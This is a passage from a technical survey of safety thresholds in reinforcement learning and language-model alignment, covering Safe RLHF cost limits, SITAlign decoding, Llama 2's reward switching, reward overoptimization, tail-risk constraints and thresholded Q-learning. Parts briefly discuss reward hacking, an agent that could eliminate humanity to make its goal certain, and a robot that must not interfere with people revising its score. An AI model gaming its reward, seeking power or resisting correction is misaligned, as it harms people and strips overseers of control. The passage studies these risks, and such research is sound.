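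SITAlign applies the threshold while the model is writing, without retraining it. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, SITAlign takes ten candidate tokens and samples continuations to estimate the final scores that each would lead to. With one threshold, it then picks token z with probability proportional to

π(z | s) × exp((Q₁(s, z) + λQ₂(s, z)) / β)

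Here s is the prompt plus the text so far, and π(z | s) is the unmodified model's probability of choosing z. Q₁ and Q₂ are the expected final scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, λ is the Lagrange multiplier, and a larger β keeps the choice closer to the unmodified model. Searching for the exact multiplier at every token would take too long, so SITAlign computes an approximate one from a single formula. The paper's theorems bound the resulting loss in the Lagrangian, which mixes helpfulness with the constraint, so they don't guarantee that the text meets the threshold.

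Chehade and colleagues compared SITAlign with MOD, a decoding method that maximizes a weighted sum of the scores. They measured win-tie rates, the share of prompts on which GPT-4 rated a method's response at least as highly as the unmodified model's. On PKU-SafeRLHF, SITAlign improved the win-tie rate for helpfulness by 22.3% over MOD. But MOD had the higher win-tie rate for harmlessness, and a smaller weight on harmlessness might have made it more helpful. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from using a threshold and how much came from demanding less harmlessness.

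They also write that choosing a threshold is "not particularly challenging in practice" for a given reward model. That is fair with respect to the labour, since GPT-4 can rate a few hundred responses quickly, but the resulting threshold is much less reliable.

The threshold depends on the reward model. Subtracting 5 from every score would leave the model's predicted preferences unchanged, but the threshold would have to move from −12 to −17. In a second experiment, with humour as the secondary objective, the threshold was −0.5. A different set of prompts could also change the threshold, because scores aren't comparable from prompt to prompt. GPT-4 both calibrated the threshold and evaluated the final responses, so if it misses some kind of harm, the evaluation won't reveal the mistake in the threshold.

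The sample may also have been small. The paper's notation suggests 20 responses per bin, which would put 40 responses at −12 or above. If GPT-4 judged 37 of those 40 harmless, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 80% to 97%.

Decoding adds another problem because it changes which responses appear. Suppose 84% of responses scoring between −12 and −6 are harmless, as are 98% of those scoring between −6 and 0. If the two ranges contain equal numbers of responses, 91% are harmless overall. A decoder that trades harmlessness for helpfulness will tend to produce responses scoring just above −12, where the harmless share is closer to 84%.

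In their main experiments, Chehade and colleagues used a different standard, a 50% win-tie rate for harmlessness. A threshold of −12 also happened to meet this standard. But the win-tie rate only compares a response with the unmodified model's response to the same prompt. If the unmodified model often gave dangerous answers, a method could reach 50% while giving dangerous answers too.

Someone must also decide whether one harmful response in ten is acceptable, since GPT-4's ratings can't determine that. Chehade and colleagues acknowledge that acceptable thresholds can vary widely across users, contexts and tasks. Most of the difficulty is in agreeing on the judge, the prompts and the tolerable share of harm, after which finding the cut-off is easy.

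### Labels that fix a zero point

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) had earlier given zero on the harmfulness scale a fixed meaning. Crowdworkers labelled a response harmless only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation, and harmful otherwise. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and labels together trained a cost model C. Costs are converted to probabilities in the same way as in Li and colleagues' method, so a cost of 0 means a 50% chance of a harmful label, −1 means 27%, and −3 means 4.7%.

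Dai and colleagues first required the cost C to be at most 0 for every response. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost over prompts and responses instead. They trained Alpaca-7B, an early open model, in three rounds, with a limit of 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. The zero point came from the labels, but the researchers chose the limits.

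Over the three rounds, the share of responses that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This drop can't be attributed to the stricter limit alone, because each round also used new preference data, and from the second round the researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

The zero point is also less exact than it looks in the formula. Crowdworkers agreed on safety only 66.53% of the time, though they agreed even less often, 61.65% of the time, when they gave a single overall preference. The cost model reproduced the safety labels with 95.62% accuracy in the first round and about 85% in the later ones. Different crowdworkers or a retrained model could easily have put a response near zero on the other side.

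Later methods have mostly kept this arrangement. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines a response as safe if its cost is at most zero and assumes a threshold of zero without loss of generality. This is mathematically correct, since one can subtract any limit from every cost, but it moves the choice of limit into the cost model. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls its threshold "user-specified" and takes its scores from the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released. Crowdworkers' judgements from 2023 therefore determine what a cost of zero means in a 2026 experiment. Safety Gym's limit of 25 has similarly remained in use after the experiments that introduced it.

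Most of the changes since then concern how training enforces a limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet the limit, and adds a statistical framework that provides one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty. Neither change helps a developer decide whether the limit should be 0, −3 or −6.

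### Finding the weight once the limit is known

Dai and colleagues tested whether they needed an adaptive multiplier at all. They trained models on the fixed combination

reward − ν × cost

with seven weights ν: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with those of Alpaca-7B. Weights of 5 and above improved harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 and below did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced, but Safe RLHF still improved more. Its multiplier fell once the model met the limit, which kept training from pursuing harmlessness further than necessary.

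This is good evidence that an adaptive multiplier works better than a coarse set of guesses. It is weaker evidence against fixed weights in general, because of a feature of language-model training that Space Traders lacks. Training normally includes a penalty on the KL divergence between the new model and a reference model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show that with this penalty, each weight λ has exactly one best policy:

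π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward, c the cost and β the strength of the KL penalty. The average cost never rises as the weight λ rises, so a simple search can find the λ that meets a given limit.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a detailed reply or a cautious one to a prompt. The detailed reply has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, the cautious one has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1, and β is 1. The odds of the detailed reply are then exp(2 − 2λ) to 1.

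| Weight λ | Share of detailed replies | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 1.55 | 25% | −0.50 |
| 2 | 12% | −0.76 |

A limit of −0.5 corresponds to a weight of about 1.55, with none of the ties or jumps of Space Traders. A fixed weight could in theory have matched Safe RLHF's limit, but Dai and colleagues would have had to know that weight in advance, and they tested no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. In practice, training doesn't reach the exact optimum, so changing the weight during training may also help for other reasons.

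Chittepu and colleagues use their result to avoid retraining the language model. They estimate λ on a small set of calibration prompts, then use the combined score r − λc to choose among the model's responses. In the simplest version, the model writes several complete responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. They warn that the estimate may be sensitive to differences between the calibration prompts and those that users send. Their method finds the right λ for a given limit, which they call the safety budget, but doesn't help anyone choose that limit.

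### A cut-off that switches between two scores

Meta used a cut-off in a different way when it trained its Llama 2 chat models. As *Llama 2* (2023) describes, one reward model scored responses for safety and another scored them for helpfulness. Training used only one of the two scores for each response:

- the safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe response, or if the safety score was below 0.15
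- the helpfulness score in all other cases

Meta chose a safety-score cut-off of 0.15 for filtering unsafe responses. It reports that, on its own safety test set, 89% of the responses the filter flagged were unsafe (precision) and the filter flagged 55% of all unsafe responses (recall). At those rates, for every 1,000 unsafe responses, the filter would miss 450 and wrongly flag about 68 safe ones. A higher cut-off would catch more unsafe responses but would probably also flag more safe ones. Training used the safety score on prompts tagged as risky regardless of the cut-off, which made up for some of the misses.

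The rule resembles thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO) in that safety above 0.15 adds nothing to the score on an untagged prompt. But it can rank a less safe response first where TLO would not. For example, a response with a safety score of 0.14 receives 0.14, while one with a safety score of 0.16 and a helpfulness score of 0.05 receives only 0.05. TLO would rank the second response higher.

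The 0.15 threshold determines which score the training uses, but it doesn't cap the share of unsafe responses from the finished model. Dai and colleagues cite Llama 2 as an example of combining several reward models in a way that requires adjusting the balance between them by hand. Safe RLHF and its successors replace that adjustment with a separate cost model and an explicit limit on the cost model's average output.

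### Where a higher score stops helping

Developers can also limit the scores they want to raise. After enough training, a model may earn higher scores from the reward model in ways that people dislike, such as with long-winded replies or invented facts that give an impression of expertise. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues call the score at which quality starts to fall the "proxy point" and use it as a threshold in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023).

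Researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations, using two scores as rewards. METEOR measures how closely a reply's wording matches a reference reply, and the intent score measures whether the reply does the same kind of thing as the reference, such as asking a question. They measured quality by averaging several other automatic measures of wording and variety. When they trained on either reward alone, quality rose at first and then fell.

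The two rewards are correlated, so raising one affects the useful range of the other. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface to quality as a function of both rewards and used the reward values at its peak as thresholds. These thresholds worked better than the two proxy points they had found separately.

Their most successful method makes closeness to the original GPT-2 the primary objective. The usual rewards become secondary objectives, and both scores must hit their thresholds exactly. This produced better text than standard training with fixed weights when both approaches had ten preliminary runs for tuning. With minimum levels instead of exact targets, the intent score drifted above its proxy point and the final quality was slightly lower. Maximizing the rewards as usual, with the proxy points as ceilings, kept both scores in range but gave worse results, which the researchers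 attribute to unstable training.

The exact values mattered. When the thresholds were 10% lower, quality improved quickly but levelled off too early. Raising them by 10% gave too little weight to closeness and pushed the scores past the point where they were useful. Few limits in the literature have been tested this directly, with values both above and below the chosen one.

Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence has a weakness, which is that it depended on a measure of true quality. In a real product, developers would have to pause training to collect human ratings. The experiment used automatic measures instead, so the proxy points mark where two kinds of automatic measure diverge, and human readers might have placed them elsewhere. The researchers also tested a more efficient search that adjusts the thresholds within a single, longer training run. It performed well, though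 they caution that the range of possible thresholds was small enough for the search to have started near a good pair.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeats the approach with a language-model-based reward model, using a "gold" model to stand in for true quality. It finds the proxy point in several runs and keeps the most conservative point. This adds a margin for error but still requires the gold model.

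Other current methods try to stop the decline without locating a proxy point. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes budgets on the KL divergence from the original model, bounded rewards, and warning signs that developers can use to decide when to stop training. Developers have to choose numerical limits for these controls too. KL divergence is easier to measure than true quality, but the same amount of divergence can be harmless on one task and damaging on another.

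### Limits relative to an earlier model

Companies often adapt a finished model to a new task, and this fine-tuning can wear away its safety training. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the damage by comparing the new model with the one before fine-tuning. For each example in a safety dataset, they compute

Δ = log π_ref(y | x) − log π(y | x)

where y is a safe response to the prompt x. If Δ is 0.1, the new model is about 10% less likely to give exactly that response. Their rule allows Δ to exceed 0.1 on at most 5% of the examples. Unlike a cut-off of −12, these numbers don't depend on a reward model's arbitrary scale.

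Counting violations gives training no gradual signal to follow, because an example either exceeds 0.1 or doesn't. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace each count with a ramp, max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0), and require its average to be at most 0.05. With these settings the ramp simplifies to max(10Δ, 0), so the actual requirement is

average of max(Δ, 0) ≤ 0.005

This guarantees the 5% rule on the examples it covers but is much stricter. If Δ were 0.01 on every example, no example would come near 0.1, yet the average would be twice the allowed level. Improvements on some examples also can't offset damage on others.

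In their experiments, each model first had safety training and then learned a new task from data in which half the examples were harmful. A classifier checked the responses to 700 harmful prompts and counted a response as harmful if it assigned a probability above 0.4 to any category of harm. These are the shares of harmful responses when the new task was judging the sentiment of a text:

| Model | Original | After safety training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the limit |
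|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0% | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4% | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% |

The limit kept each model about as safe as it was before fine-tuning. But the safety training had already made two of the three models worse by this measure, and the limit kept them that way. The Llama model gave harmful responses to more than three-quarters of the prompts while staying close to its reference. A relative limit suits a developer who already trusts the earlier model, but other developers need an absolute limit as well.

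### Priorities without numbers

Some rules for model behaviour rank goals without giving a number. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct puts human control above finishing a task (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, September 2026). Under the draft, a model should let a task fail if it can complete it only by getting round the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

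This is a lexicographic ordering stated in words. It gives a clear answer when an operator tells the model to stop, because no amount of progress on the task can justify carrying on. It is harder to apply when interference with human control is only possible. Suppose a model is clearing space on a full disk, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that an old log file matters to someone monitoring the system. A strict ranking would forbid deleting the file, along with many other routine actions that carry similar risks. For the model to finish ordinary work, someone has to set a threshold for how large a risk counts as interference.

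Developers can build a ranking into the training data. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a 2025 method for models that learn from pairs of responses. The method relabels any response that violates the safety guidelines as the worse of the pair, however helpful it is. This requires no multiplier or limit on average cost, but someone still has to decide which responses violate the guidelines. If a classifier makes that decision from a probability, the developer has to choose a cut-off, as Meta did with 0.15.

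## What harm can a met threshold still allow?

A policy that meets its threshold can still cause a rare disaster, give unsafe answers to some prompts, or damage something nobody measured. It may also have passed its test by luck. Researchers have proposed fixes for each of these problems, but most of them require giving up reward, running many more tests, or choosing more numbers.

### Rare disasters

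Suppose a robot has a limit of 25 on its expected cost per episode. It does no harm in 99 episodes out of 100 and has a cost of 2,500 in the remaining one. Its average cost is exactly 25, so it meets the limit. A second robot has a cost of 26 in every episode, so it exceeds the limit.

A threshold can restrict more than the average across episodes. A per-episode limit applies to each episode, and a chance constraint limits the probability of a bad one. A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) applies to the average of the limited quantity over the worst episodes, here the worst 10%.

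| Limit | 99 episodes at 0, one at 2,500 | Every episode at 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Average at most 25 | 25, met | 26, broken |
| Every episode at most 25 | broken | broken |
| At most 5% of episodes above 25 | 1%, met | 100%, broken |
| Worst 10% average at most 25 | 250, broken | 26, broken |

The chance constraint accepts the first robot because disasters are rare enough, and would still accept it if each one cost a million. CVaR accounts for the size of the disaster. The first robot's worst ten episodes, one disaster and nine harmless ones, have an average cost of 250. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) contrasts CVaR with value at risk, the highest cost to expect at a given confidence level. At 90% confidence, the first robot's value at risk is zero.

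CVaR is still an average, though over fewer episodes. If the disaster happened once in 1,000 episodes, the worst 10% would average 25 and the robot would pass. Only the per-episode limit rules out the disaster, but it can make performance on the other objective much worse. In Space Traders, requiring every mission to succeed raises the average time from 11.2 to 22.

Real training runs show the same gap between the average and the worst cases. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran trained policies for 100 episodes each on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with the usual limit of 25 on average cost. On the goal-reaching task, CPO met the limit with an average cost of 19, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139. It also earned a reward of only 2.9, compared with about 25 for three other methods, all of which exceeded the limit. The robot trained with CPO was therefore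 doing little of its task and still had very bad episodes.

They then tried four stricter kinds of constraint on the same task. In one, the agent could see how much of its allowance remained, and in another, the multiplier rose in response to the worst recent episodes. As the penalties grew stronger, the reward fell towards zero, but the worst 10% of episodes still averaged more than about 130.

Running robots with a speed limit were much easier to control. One method, adapted from earlier work, penalizes the worst predicted safety costs. It earned a reward of 2,868 on HalfCheetah with a safety cost of zero, and simpler versions also worked. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a tail limit is achievable when episodes that are both safe and productive happen often. That was true of the running robots, but when the same method trained a robot to press buttons, only 7% of its episodes were safe.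 Tetteh and Fleming point out that every success was on a running task and every failure on a navigation task, so something else about those tasks could explain the difference.

### Scoring the average or averaging the scores

The choice between these limits is part of a more general one. A designer can average the outcomes of many episodes and score the result, or score each episode and average the scores. Suppose an outcome scores 1 if the cost is at most 25 and 0 otherwise. Consider two policies:

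- Policy P has a cost of 0 in 99% of episodes and 2,600 in the rest.
- Policy Q has a cost of 20 in half its episodes and 30 in the other half.

P's average cost is 26, which scores 0, and Q's is 25, which scores 1. If the designer scores each episode and then averages the scores, P gets 0.99 and Q only 0.5. The ranking reverses because a pass-or-fail score ignores how bad a failure is. If the designer instead penalizes each episode by the amount its cost exceeds 25, the average penalty is 25.75 for P and 2.5 for Q, so Q is better again. Averaging episode scores therefore protects against disasters only if the scores reflect their size.

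*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example with two objectives in which one policy has the higher average on both but scores zero in every episode. This can happen if the score multiplies the two totals and each episode achieves only one of them, like a courier who always brings either the printer or the ink but never both.

Scoring whole episodes makes learning harder. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that the order of scoring and averaging doesn't matter when the score is a weighted sum, but that other scores break the Bellman equation, on which most learning algorithms rely. That equation splits a total into the current reward and the value of what follows. With a limit of 25 collisions per episode, one more collision stays within the limit after 3 but exceeds it after 25, so its effect on the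 score depends on how many came before. Adding the running total to the agent's state restores the equation but gives the agent many more states to learn about.

Some harms don't depend on the total. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) recommends scoring each step separately when a combination is dangerous at that moment. For example, a car may drive fast or pass close to pedestrians, but it shouldn't do both at once. Its average speed and average distance from pedestrians wouldn't show whether it had.

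### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

A language model's safety cost is averaged over prompts as well as over randomness, so good behaviour on one prompt can offset bad behaviour on another. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and +5, where a cost above zero means the answer is unsafe. The average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero, although half the answers are unsafe.

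Their method, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces each cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging. The two answers then count as 0 and 5, and the average of 2.5 reveals the violation. Extra caution on the first prompt can no longer make up for harm on the second. Training works as follows:

1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and a cost model divides the answers into safe and unsafe.
2. Safe answers train the model only to be more helpful.
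3. Unsafe answers train it on a mixture of helpfulness and cost, with weight λ on the cost.
4. λ rises in proportion to the batch's average excess, up to a cap, and never falls.

Peng and colleagues trained two small models with the public reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. A cost model and GPT-4 then judged the results on different sets of prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
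|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | instruction tuning only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

In the Llama model trained with Safe RLHF, safe answers offset unsafe ones, so the average cost was far below zero even though the cost model rated almost a quarter of the answers unsafe. RePO did better on both models, and the reward model rated its answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's.

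It is less clear how much of the gain came from the rectification. On Llama, RePO also reached a much lower average cost, so a stricter average limit might have closed part of the gap. On Alpaca, the averages are closer, but RePO was compared with a model that the Safe RLHF team had trained and released. In a more direct test, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training on the average limit made it no safer, but RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

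When every answer must be safe, the excess can't fall below zero, so no policy can meet the requirement with a margin, and the usual guarantees for Lagrange multipliers no longer apply. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that enforcing a limit on each answer makes training brittle by focusing it on the worst violation. Its own penalty is max(average cost − d, 0), which is zero for the pair of answers costing −10 and +5. The objection only partly applies to RePO, which averages the violations.

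More recent methods compare whole distributions of costs. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, rank the costs of a new model's answers and those of a reference model from lowest to highest, then compare them rank by rank. The constraint requires the improvements to add up to a set amount. In its basic form, it ignores ranks where the new model is worse. Reducing the lower half of the costs by 20 would satisfy a requirement of 10 even if the most harmful answers became more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if these increases in cost vanish, and write that the increases typically shrink during training.

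Giving more weight to the highest costs addresses this. The CVaR version produced 97% safe answers, against 93% for Safe RLHF and 92% for the basic version. Its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, so judging by the average would have favoured the model with more unsafe answers. The CVaR version won fewer helpfulness comparisons, but some other weightings matched Safe RLHF on helpfulness and gave about 96% safe answers.

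A tail limit can also apply within each prompt. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 method that raises the average reward of the worst share of responses to each prompt. This matters when a model usually answers a question well but occasionally gives a dangerous reply to it.

### Policies that pass by luck

A team estimates a policy's cost from a finite number of episodes, so the estimate may be too low. Picking the best of many policies increases this risk. Suppose a team tests ten policies that each have a true cost of 30 and one with a true cost of 20, against a limit of 25. The ten policies over the limit earn more reward because they take more risks. Each estimate has a standard error of 4, so about two-thirds of estimates are within 4 of the true cost.

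Each unsafe policy has an 11% chance of passing the test with an estimate below 25. With ten such policies, there is a 67% chance that at least one passes, and the team will then choose it because it earns more than the safe policy. Training makes such mistakes more likely, since the best policies tend to lie right at the limit, where a small error in the estimate can let an unsafe policy pass.

A stricter passing mark helps, but it also rejects good policies:

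| Estimate needed to pass | One unsafe policy passes | At least one of ten passes | The safe policy passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 67% | 89% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 6% | 50% |

*Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2014) builds the margin into the search by letting the user choose how confident to be that an option meets the limit. This choice directly sets the trade-off between performance on the main objective and the risk of breaking the limit. One suggested use is designing a low-calorie cookie, where each recipe takes effort to test and the measurements are noisy.

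Another repair is to test the chosen policy again on new data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* splits its data in two. The algorithm uses one part to choose a candidate and the other to calculate an upper bound on how far the candidate exceeds the limit. If the bound is above zero, it returns "No Solution Found". A candidate that did well by chance on the first part has no advantage on the second. The method belongs to a family called Seldonian algorithms. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) recounts that earlier versions for digital marketing required only that performance improve with high probability.

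In the example, the 95% upper bound is the new estimate plus 6.6, so a candidate needs an estimate of 18.4 or less to pass. A policy with a true cost of 30 passes about once in 500 tests. The safe policy passes only 35% of the time, but four times as many test episodes would raise this to 80%. The protection also depends on testing once, because if a team keeps submitting candidates until one passes, that one may again have passed by luck.

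Rare disasters are especially hard to test for. Suppose the disaster now costs 5,000 and still happens in 1% of episodes, so the true average is 50. A test of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no disaster. The estimated cost and its estimated standard error are then both zero, so a bound calculated from the spread of the data would also be zero. If no episode can cost more than 5,000, the team needs about 600 episodes without incident to be 95% confident that the average is below 25. CVaR limits have the same difficulty because they depend on the rarest data. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) reports that such limits have led to fewer violations than average-cost limits, but warns that estimating CVaR from samples can become less accurate in complex environments.

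### Harms outside the limit

Even a perfectly measured limit constrains only the quantity it is set on. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what can happen to other quantities. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world, and limited resources mean that raising one eventually requires lowering another. A robot maximizes a score that includes only some of these attributes.

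They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the score. A second theorem gives conditions under which people's welfare ends up below any given level. Roughly, large enough changes in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall very low.

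Their example is a system that recommends content. People value its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four may add up to at most 100. Suppose that none can fall below zero, and that the system starts with high diversity and well-being:

| Situation | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
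|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 17.6 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Maximize revenue and engagement | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| The same, with diversity of at least 5 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5 | 0 | 17.2 |

Maximizing revenue and engagement makes people better off at first, because both start too low. Past the balanced point, further increases make them worse off. A threshold on diversity prevents part of the loss, but well-being still falls to zero, and people end up slightly worse off than at the start.

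The system also gets no reward for raising diversity above 5. Ignoring improvements beyond a threshold can be wasteful even when they require no trade-off. If two delivery routes are equally fast and one causes 24 collisions while the other causes 2, a limit of 25 ranks them equally. Subtracting a tiny multiple of the number of collisions from the reward would break such ties. To trade more than a tiny amount of speed for fewer collisions, the designer would have to choose a larger weight, and the threshold was meant to avoid that choice.

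As one fix, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider keeping every missing attribute at its starting value, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. They admit that this is difficult when there are many attributes and they are unknown. It can also rule out improvements. In the example, freezing diversity and well-being at 6.8 leaves no resources for more revenue or engagement, so the total stays at 17.6 when 20 is possible.

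Their other fix is for people to revise the score regularly. If the robot may behave in the worst possible way between revisions, the best plan is to switch it off at once, since it could destroy something valuable for a tiny gain. If it never wastes resources, people can keep improving the world by basing the score on the attributes that matter most at the time. They have to revise the score before the world changes much, and the robot must not interfere with this. They also have to notice what is happening to every attribute, which is hard because some, such as community well-being, are difficult to measure. Designers tend to leave those attributes out of the score for the same reason.

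### Bounding the primary objective too

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot does damage because it maximizes its score. Jobst Heitzig, a co-author of Dima and colleagues' aspiration-based method, argues in *My lab's small AI safety agenda* that powerful agents shouldn't maximize any objective, because nobody can specify human welfare well enough for them to maximize it safely. He proposes that people ask for a reasonable amount instead.

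For example, the recommender could aim for a combined revenue and engagement of 10. The balanced state, with all four attributes at 5, meets this target, but so does a state with revenue and engagement at 5 and diversity and well-being at zero. Bounding the primary objective removes the reason to sacrifice diversity and well-being, but it doesn't protect either of them.

Dima and colleagues therefore use the remaining freedom to favour cautious actions. At each step, their algorithm calculates which expected totals each action would still allow. It can then select an action by any criterion and, if necessary, mix it with others to keep the expected total on target. Their suggested criteria include staying close to a default policy learned from people and avoiding states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable. They advise against optimizing these criteria fully, since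 that could bring back the problems of maximization. Choosing at random among adequate actions may itself be safer, because a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

The upper bound is essential. An agent required only to achieve at least a given amount may still maximize, because the maximum also meets that requirement.

The guarantee covers expected totals, so as with other averages, individual runs can still miss the target. Suppose a robot should deliver 10 parcels. One action leads to between 12 and 15 deliveries, and another to between 4 and 8. The algorithm can aim for 12 after the first action and 8 after the second, and choose each action half the time. The robot then averages 10 deliveries but never makes exactly 10. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that reduce this variation.

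One objection readers raised to Heitzig's post was that any agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it were maximizing some function. Heitzig replied that one can always construct such a function after the fact, but that the danger comes from an algorithm that searches for the maximum of a function given in advance. This answers the objection as stated, but it doesn't show that an agent without such a search is safe.

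Another reader argued that the real problem is a highly capable agent whose goals differ from ours. In this reader's view, a world that is 10% paperclips and 90% other things nobody wants would be no better than one made entirely of paperclips. Heitzig agreed that avoiding maximization isn't enough, but considered it necessary and thought people might survive in a world that was 10% paperclips. Heitzig had also seen no formal argument that a non-maximizing agent would seek power as readily as a maximizer. The reader shared the intuition that it would be less likely to, but didn't want to rely on intuition when the stakes were so high.

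An agent with a bounded goal can also end up maximizing its probability of meeting that goal. An agent told to make a billion paperclips might eliminate humanity to make success more certain. Heitzig proposes including in the goal a required probability of success well below 100%, so that the agent has no reason to keep raising its chances. The user then has to accept that the agent may choose a less reliable plan than the best one available.

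One reader asked whether such an AI would refuse to find the cheapest flight from London to New York. The user could instead ask for any flight below a certain price, but would have to know what price was reasonable, because bounding the primary objective means choosing a threshold for it too.

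## Why do agents that check the threshold at every step choose wrongly?

An agent that checks a threshold at every step usually compares the threshold with the outcome it expects from that step onwards. But a threshold on an average applies to the whole policy, so the right choice also depends on episodes that ended before reaching that step. Small random errors in the agent's estimates can also move an option across the threshold. On Space Traders, a standard method of this kind found the best deterministic policy in only one of 20 training runs.

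### Thresholded Q-learning

Q-learning is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns a number Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. This number estimates the total reward the agent will get if it takes a now and the best available actions afterwards. When an action earns reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) a small fraction of the way towards

r + γ × (highest Q-value in s′)

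The fraction is the learning rate. This update relies on the Bellman equation.

In *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998), Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari extended this to objectives with an order of importance. In their example, a hungry donkey stands between two plates of food. If it goes to one plate, someone may steal the other, so a donkey that refuses to risk either plate never moves and starves. They suggest minimizing the number of stolen plates, subject to eating enough to stay alive.

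In thresholded Q-learning, the agent learns a separate Q-value for each objective. It then applies thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO) to the actions in one state instead of to whole policies. To do this, it clips each action's value on the thresholded objective at the threshold, then compares the actions.

### Why the Bellman equation no longer holds

Gabor and colleagues' algorithm stores the clipped values and uses them in later updates. This causes errors when outcomes depend on chance, because clipping values before averaging them can give a lower result than clipping their average. In Space Traders, a ship at planet B that takes the Indirect route home always succeeds, so the true value there is 1.00 and the clipped value is 0.88. A ship that leaves A by the Direct route reaches B 90% of the time. The stored success rate for taking Direct and then Indirect (DI) is therefore 0.9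 × 0.88 = 0.792, which is below the 0.88 threshold, although the true rate is 0.90.

This error never makes a policy appear to meet the threshold when it doesn't. However, Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may lose the best solutions. Their experiments didn't test this, because the agents played tic-tac-toe, with winning or drawing ranked above finishing quickly, and had no threshold on an average to meet.

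Later versions store the unclipped values and clip them only when choosing an action. This corrects the arithmetic, but the Bellman equation still fails because a limit on an average can make the best action in one state depend on what happens in other states, as in Haviv's example.

### The wrong choice at planet B

Ding and colleagues tested a version that tries to account for the past. The agent keeps a running total of the rewards it expected to earn on the way to its current state, and adds this total to each action's value before comparing the sum with the threshold.

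In Space Traders, the total doesn't help the agent choose, because the agent gets its one point for success only when it returns to A. At B its total is zero whichever route it took. The Direct route home meets the threshold when judged from B alone and is faster than the Indirect one, so the agent picks it, even if it also left A by the Direct route, on which one mission in ten fails before reaching B.

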